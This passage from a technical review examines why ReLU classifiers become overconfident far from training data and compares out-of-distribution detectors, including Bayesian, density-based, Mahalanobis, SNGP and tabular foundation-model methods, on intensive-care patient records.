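Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. They replace a network's fixed weights with a Gaussian distribution over weights and average the resulting predictions. For two classes, they prove under standard approximations that confidence far from the data stays below a limit smaller than 1, even when only the last layer's weights are given a distribution.

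If the network's logit has mean m and variance v, the averaged probability is approximately

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function. Far from the data, m grows in proportion to the distance, and so does the square root of v. The fraction therefore approaches a constant instead of infinity. For example, if the logit's slope has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, confidence settles at about 69%. With a standard deviation of only 0.2, it settles above 90%.

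This is compatible with Theorem 1. Each set of weights drawn from the distribution defines an ordinary ReLU network whose predictions become certain far from the data. When the slope has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, about 69% of the draws have a positive slope and predict one class, while the rest predict the other. The score still becomes constant, as the theorem requires, but it settles close to the value for a 7–3 split. Ulmer and Cinà mention the Bayesian approach as a possible remedy. This disagreement between draws may also explain Bayes-by-Backprop's success on corrupted patient records, which Ulmer and colleagues attribute to underfitting, since that method commonly uses Gaussian weight distributions too.

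In their experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues used a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the weights of an already trained network. They tested two-class image networks on random noise multiplied by 100. The AUC-ROC of the ordinary networks ranged from 0.002 to 0.51, and applying the approximation to the last layer raised it to between 0.94 and 0.998.

With ten classes, the results were less consistent. The same approximation, which takes little compute, still gave a network trained on handwritten digits 99.9% confidence on distant noise, with an AUC-ROC of 0.10. A more elaborate approximation over all layers reached an AUC-ROC of 0.97. The researchers had also used random noise to choose the width of the Gaussian, so the test inputs resembled the ones used for tuning.

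A limit below 1 may still be too high. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) acknowledge that the earlier bound can be loose. They add a random function whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. Its standard deviation outgrows the mean logit, so the prediction tends towards equal probabilities for all classes.

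Other researchers change the classifier itself. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit depends on the squares of the last hidden layer's values, so it eventually outgrows the other logits, which are linear in those values. For ReLU networks, they prove that almost every input is assigned to the extra class if it is moved far enough from the data. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) proves that confidence also falls with distance when a classifier is joined to a separate network that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar inputs. With all these methods, behaviour far from the data still follows a simple rule, but a safer one.

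### Ordinary values, categories and smooth activations

Theorem 1 describes a limit and doesn't give the distance at which the scores settle. In the worked example, the first class had a probability of only 0.92 at t = 10, and a network with smaller slopes would need a larger t to reach that value. Real patients' values also stay within physiological limits.

The theorem therefore explains the corrupted-feature test well but the held-out patient groups poorly. Patients admitted for planned operations mostly have ordinary values in unfamiliar combinations, and their records may lie in regions that also contain training patients. The proof does not cover uncertainty in those regions. It also excludes categorical features such as sex or type of admission, since multiplying a category by an ever larger number is meaningless. Ulmer and Cinà say these features would probably need a method that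 directly compares the old and new distributions.

They leave open whether the results extend to the GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU that is common in language models. A GELU unit multiplies its input u by Φ(u), where Φ is now the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Because the GELU is curved, the network no longer divides the input space into linear regions, so the original proof doesn't apply. But as *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) points out, the gap between the two functions disappears for large positive or negative inputs, and it is never more than about 0.17.

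That is enough to extend the convergence result, although Ulmer and Cinà don't make the argument. Along a straight line, the input to each unit in the first layer rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant. The unit's output then approaches a straight line, zero or a constant. The next layer adds up these outputs, so its units again receive inputs that are linear apart from an error that vanishes with distance. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, so the logits also become linear in the limit and the four scores converge as before. The argument also covers the similar Swish activation.

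Measurements agree with this. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 GELU networks to reproduce the curve x² between −3 and 3. Far outside that range, 14 of them grew linearly in both directions. The other levelled off on one side because all its hidden units happened to switch off there. Rocha and colleagues warn against predicting a network's behaviour from the shape of a single unit, which is flat on one side. Their networks predicted numbers rather than classes, so the results confirm how the outputs behave but don't test out-of-distribution detection.

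Many modern networks also contain layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread for every input. According to Rashid and colleagues, this keeps the logits bounded, so confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 100%. Batch normalisation doesn't guarantee this, because it rescales with averages from the training data. For infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single layer normalisation bounds the expected output at any distance from the training data, and they extended the proof to almost all popular activation functions. Bounded logits can still produce a very confident prediction, since a gap of 10 between two logits gives a probability of 99.995%.

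## Later tests and their lessons for deployment

Giovanni Cinà, a co-author of both early papers, also co-authored the first two follow-up studies on patient records. In one, he and his colleagues built on the warning about uncertainty to give advice on choosing a detector. In the other, they repeated the comparison with newer data and many more methods.

### Choosing a detector for one hospital

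Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, cite both papers when they advise hospitals to use density models instead of a classifier's uncertainty. They compared six density models and no classifiers, so their results show how well density models can work but not whether they work better than a classifier's uncertainty.

The data covered 15,753 intensive care patients at Amsterdam University Medical Centers. The density models were meant to protect a model that predicts whether a patient will die or return to intensive care within seven days of discharge. Doctors would consult this model only when considering a discharge, so its training data come from patients' last day in the unit. The density models were trained on these last-day records in some tests and on all days of a stay in others.

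The procedure starts with groups of patients for whom the model should not make predictions. They may fall outside fixed criteria (such as an age limit) or criteria that change during a stay (such as being on a ventilator), or they may have a new or rare disease. A hospital has often already excluded such patients from its training data, so a trained detector can score them directly. If there are too few excluded patients, the researchers withhold a group from training and fit a new detector for each test.

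The next step is to find out which features cause the alarms. Zadorozhny and colleagues use SHAP, which divides a model's score among its input features. If a detector has learned only from patients on one side of an age limit, its alarms about the others should depend largely on age. Zadorozhny and colleagues also suggest showing doctors the ordinary patients with the highest scores, along with the features responsible. A check like this could have shown whether the density models in *Trust Issues* told the two databases apart by differences in illness or in record-keeping.

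Speed matters mainly for these explanations. Every model scored a patient in under 0.14 seconds, but explaining one score took about 1.8 seconds for the autoencoder, 24 for a normalizing flow and 68 for a nearest-neighbour method.

Only 4.9% of the Amsterdam patients died or returned, and a density model may flag such patients just because its training data contains few of them. Doctors would then get no prediction for the patients the prediction model was built to find, so the researchers advise monitoring the scores of the rarer class.

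### The normalizing flow and COVID-19

The flow was one of the two most consistent models. A normalizing flow learns a reversible function f that turns the training data into a standard normal distribution, through a series of simple steps. Because f is reversible, the density of any input follows from the density of its transformed value:

$$p(x) = p_z(f(x))\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

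Here $p_z$ is the standard normal density, and the determinant corrects for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x. If heart rate were normally distributed with a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 15, the function would be f(x) = (x − 85)/15 and the correction would be 1/15. A heart rate of 130 would map to 3, so its density would be 0.0044/15, or about 0.0003. A heart rate of 85 would have a density of 0.027, about 90 times as high. Real flows learn curved functions of many features at once, and the Amsterdam flow had 20 layers.

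The flow detected 130 confirmed and 140 suspected COVID-19 patients, with an AUC-ROC above 0.90 for each group. The autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis exceeded 0.70 for the confirmed cases. The flow also detected patients four or five days from discharge almost perfectly.

Neither result shows that the flow would detect the patient groups in *Trust Issues*. In the test on time to discharge, the familiar patients were on their last day in the unit, so they were probably much less ill than patients with several days left. In the COVID-19 test, the familiar records covered all days of a stay, but the COVID-19 records came from a separate national collection. Some of the suspected COVID-19 patients presumably had other illnesses, yet the flow detected them about as well, so it may have responded to severe illness or differences in data collection.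 Testing it on other patients from the same months would have helped separate these explanations.

Flows also work better with continuous measurements than with categorical ones. In a version of the data where 84 of 150 features were categorical, the flow did poorly on patients who had died and undergone an autopsy. The researchers suspect that the categorical features were the cause, but there were only four patients in this group.

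### A larger benchmark

In *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023, later published in the *International Journal of Medical Informatics* in 2025), Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná tested 7 density models and 17 detectors that work on top of a trained classifier. They used data from 54,826 patients in eICU and 18,180 in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. The classifiers again predicted death in hospital, and were either plain feed-forward networks, ResNets (which add shortcut connections between layers) or transformers designed for tables.

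Some of the 17 detectors use the classifier's output, such as its maximum softmax probability. Others measure how far an input's hidden-layer values h lie from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis detector takes the distance to the nearest class:

$$d(x)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean of h for class c, and Σ describes how the hidden values vary together.

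The table gives the AUC-ROC of four detectors. The second and third use maximum softmax probability.

| Training data and unfamiliar patients | Autoencoder | Plain network, probability | Transformer, probability | ResNet, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV; eICU patients | 0.998 | 0.134 | 0.661 | 0.997 |
| eICU; MIMIC-IV patients | 0.965 | 0.512 | 0.743 | 0.969 |
| eICU; one feature × 10 | 0.805 | 0.405 | 0.509 | 0.744 |
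| eICU; one feature × 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.142 | 0.713 | 0.913 |
| MIMIC-IV cardiac unit; other units | 0.794 | 0.660 | 0.776 | 0.740 |
| eICU Caucasian patients; other ethnicities | 0.551 | 0.471 | 0.484 | 0.584 |
| eICU over-70s; younger patients | 0.500 | 0.463 | 0.481 | 0.516 |

The results confirm the central finding of 2020 for softmax scores from ordinary networks. The plain network was again more certain about most corrupted records than about intact ones. When trained on MIMIC-IV, it was also more certain about patients from the other database than about those from its own. Patient groups within one database also remained hard to detect. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that far-OOD detection appears almost solved, while near-OOD detection is still an open problem.

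The benchmark results qualify the view that detectors built on classifiers perform poorly. A classifier using the Mahalanobis distance could match the density models on far-OOD patients. The theorem for ReLU networks suggests why: as a feature grows, the hidden-layer values usually grow too, which pushes the probability towards 1 but also moves the input away from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance measures this shift, which isn't visible in the softmax output. The results don't contradict *Trust Issues*, which tested uncertainty scores but not hidden-layer distances. The benchmark didn't retest ensembles or Bayes-by-Backprop, so it doesn't show how the anchored ensemble would do on newer data.

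The transformer was less overconfident than the other two networks, and all its detectors beat chance when the unfamiliar patients came from the other database. Azizmalayeri and colleagues credit attention, which relates the features to one another. Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, may also help because it bounds the logits. But the transformer still had limits. In a two-dimensional example, its confidence rose in some directions with distance from the training data, and when feature values were scaled by a factor of 10, it detected the change no better than guessing.

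None of the detectors scored above 0.92 even when a feature was 1,000 times too large, possibly because scaling leaves values of zero unchanged.

Density models sometimes failed too. After training on eICU, the normalizing flow scored 1.000 at detecting MIMIC-IV patients. On patients from other MIMIC-IV care units, it scored 0.318, far below chance, while the autoencoder scored 0.794. A hospital that chose the flow because of the COVID-19 result could have had a misleading detector.

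A newer method has made little difference to the hardest cases. In *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) use a network built from adjustable curves. Training changes each curve only near the training values, so an unfamiliar input mostly reaches parts of the curves that still match an untrained copy of the network. On the same eICU tests, the method scored 0.614 for ethnicity and 0.505 for age. The researchers removed the feature that defined each split, so the detector had to infer a patient's age from other data that may not reveal it.

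### Whether the label is unclear or the input is new

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better uncertainty estimates would not solve the problem of detecting out-of-distribution data. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits an input, not whether the input comes from a new distribution. A network trained to tell cars from trucks may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog has the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

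A network's certainty about an image's label does not reliably show whether the image is familiar. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, show several objects, which makes their single label uncertain. When Li and colleagues used scores based on the logits to distinguish these familiar images from unfamiliar ones, the AUC-ROC was only about 0.6. Networks were also as certain about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as about familiar photographs.

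Distances between hidden-layer values have a related weakness, because training doesn't encourage a classifier to learn features beyond those that help separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The hidden values for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537.

They then examined the usual remedies:

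- **Bayesian methods.** They fitted a Laplace approximation to the last layer of an image classifier, the approach that Kristiadi and colleagues had recommended against overconfidence. As the training data grew, the range of plausible weights narrowed, and detection worsened until it approached that of a single network.
- **Ensembles.** The objection here is conceptual. Disagreement between members reflects doubt about the right weights, and with unlimited familiar data that doubt would disappear, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist.
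- **Scale.** Larger models and more varied training data helped, but slowly. Even for a very large model trained on internet-scale data, a linear classifier that had seen labelled examples of both groups left an error of over 5% on a hard test. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, though a non-linear classifier might reduce it.
- **Training on unfamiliar examples.** Teaching a network to be uncertain about a set of outside images improved detection on most tests with new classes. It also cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

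The argument about unlimited data is strongest when familiar data can fully determine a model's weights, as with the single linear layer in the Bayesian experiment. It is weaker when a model's uncertainty depends directly on distance to the training points, because more data in one region doesn't necessarily make the model certain about another.

The car-and-truck example also involves a new class, which doesn't occur in mortality prediction. For cases where only the features change, Li and colleagues argue instead that good models should give stable predictions when irrelevant features change, which conflicts with using those predictions to detect the change. A mortality model that works well for planned admissions need not become uncertain about them. The hospital therefore has to decide whether it wants a model that works well on new kinds of patients or one that flags them.

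### The limits of density models

Li and colleagues argue that switching to a density model does not remove the difficulty. A density model estimates p(x), how common an input is among familiar data. The best possible detector would compare p(x) with how common the input is among unfamiliar data, but nobody knows the latter in advance.

They illustrate the gap with a single feature. Familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while unfamiliar values have mean 2 and the same spread. A perfect density model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUC-ROC of about 0.86. Flagging only high values gives 0.92. A density model behaves like this second rule only if its mean moves towards minus infinity, which makes it fit the familiar data very poorly.

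Experiments on images showed the same conflict. Normalizing flows that fitted photographs of faces better were not consistently better at detecting other pictures, and a modern diffusion model failed badly when its training loss was used as the score. Zadorozhny and colleagues had suspected that the known failures of flows on images come from correlations between neighbouring pixels and would matter less in tabular data. But the flow scored only 0.318 on MIMIC-IV care units, so such failures can also occur in tabular data. The advice to prefer density models is therefore more useful as a starting point for testing than as a general rule.

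### Ulmer's later work

Ulmer returned to the subject with text. Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, compared eight models on tasks in English, Danish and Finnish. They cite *Know Your Limits* for the finding that the probabilities of ReLU networks saturate, and for this reason they include a score computed from the logits $z_k$ of the K classes:

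$$\frac{K}{K+\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

"Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP" suggests that the Dempster-Shafer metric might be more informative about unfamiliar data because it bypasses the softmax. However, the metric still falls to zero if any logit grows without limit.

The study still uses AUC-ROC on unfamiliar text to judge uncertainty, but only because a good model ought to be less certain about unfamiliar data. In keeping with the practical warning of 2020, the researchers write in a footnote that they "do not advocate for actually using uncertainty for OOD detection".

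The results varied greatly by task. On English voice commands outside the system's scope, a single recurrent network scored 0.88 and an ensemble scored 0.92. A recurrent network trained on Danish news performed at chance level on Danish tweets, where only models built on BERT, a pre-trained language model, did visibly better. Uncertainty estimates for unfamiliar text sometimes got worse with more training data, which resembles the later result of Li and colleagues.

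Ulmer's doctoral thesis uses the earlier proof and these language experiments to investigate how a model's built-in assumptions affect its uncertainty. It also develops a way to estimate a large language model's confidence with a second model, which receives only the input and the generated text.

### Networks that keep track of distance

One alternative is to make the classifier sensitive to how far an input is from the training data. Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, tested a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). Its hidden layers are constrained to keep distant inputs far apart, and its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, whose variance grows with distance from the training data.

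They compared it with an ensemble on 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III, using transformers for both. The two predicted death about equally well, with AUC-ROCs of 0.855 and 0.858. To create unfamiliar patients, the researchers replaced some or all of a record's entries with random numbers or with entries from other patients. They set the alarm threshold so that 30% of ordinary test patients exceeded it.

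| Replacement entries | Missed by the ensemble | Missed by the SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Other patients' entries | 33.7% | 22.3% |

The swapped entries are the more realistic test, since each value is plausible and only the combination is strange. The SNGP did better, but the alarm would still be hard to use. If 20 of 1,000 patients resembled these altered records, the SNGP would flag about 16 of them and raise 294 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 20 would be correct. Lindenmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the altered records may contain combinations that no real patient has. They suspect that the transformers limited the SNGP, because standard attention does not preserve distances. In the 2022 language study, the SNGP version of BERT was among the weaker models at the tasks themselves.

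### New patients, familiar outcomes

Recent tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, read a table of labelled examples and predict new rows without further training. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, tested whether these models can recognise rows from an unknown class when every test row also comes from a new source, such as a new person or a later period.

Under a simplified model of this kind of prediction, confidence provably falls back to a default level far from the examples. This is the opposite of what happens in a ReLU network, but it also causes problems. On one dataset of gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for people in its examples, 0.51 for new people making known gestures, and 0.76 for an unknown gesture. Confidence therefore fell further for the harmless change, a new person, than for the important one, a new gesture. On three other datasets, rows far from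 the examples received higher confidence, so the simplified model does not always apply.

Across 14 tables, confidence had a mean AUC-ROC of 0.566, while distance to the nearest examples reached 0.742. Wu and colleagues raised this to 0.818 by removing whole groups from the examples and scoring each group against the rest. The resulting scores show what to expect from new but ordinary data, and the detector compares the scores of new rows with them.

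They also found that common tests make detectors look better than they are. When the in-distribution test rows came from sources the model had already seen, AUC-ROC was 5 to 16 points higher on a 100-point scale. A random split of eICU has the same weakness, because it can put patients from one hospital in both the training and the test data. Developers who plan to move a model to a new hospital should hold out entire hospitals to learn how many false alarms the move alone will cause.

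Whether those alarms are false depends on what the detector is for. *Trust Issues* counted every new patient group as something to detect, while Wu and colleagues want a detector to accept new groups as long as the known classes still apply. Lu and Ishwaran (2026), in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, propose a method between these two positions. They train a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, and identify the features that affect its predictions. They then score a new patient by the average distance to comparable training patients, measured only on those features.

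This would avoid many alarms about harmless differences, such as a patient's sex when the model predicts equally well for men and women. But a new disease could make a previously irrelevant symptom important, and the detector would still leave that symptom out. Lu and Ishwaran also point out that no detector of this type can pick up a change in the link between features and outcome if the features look the same. A better treatment could halve the death rate without triggering an alarm, so a hospital still has to compare predictions with outcomes.

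Azizmalayeri's doctoral thesis, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (2026), adds to the evidence that models make worse predictions for out-of-distribution patients. It reports this decline in two applications, comparing the quality of intensive-care units and predicting falls. When units are compared, the errors could distort a hospital's rating as well as a patient's risk estimate.
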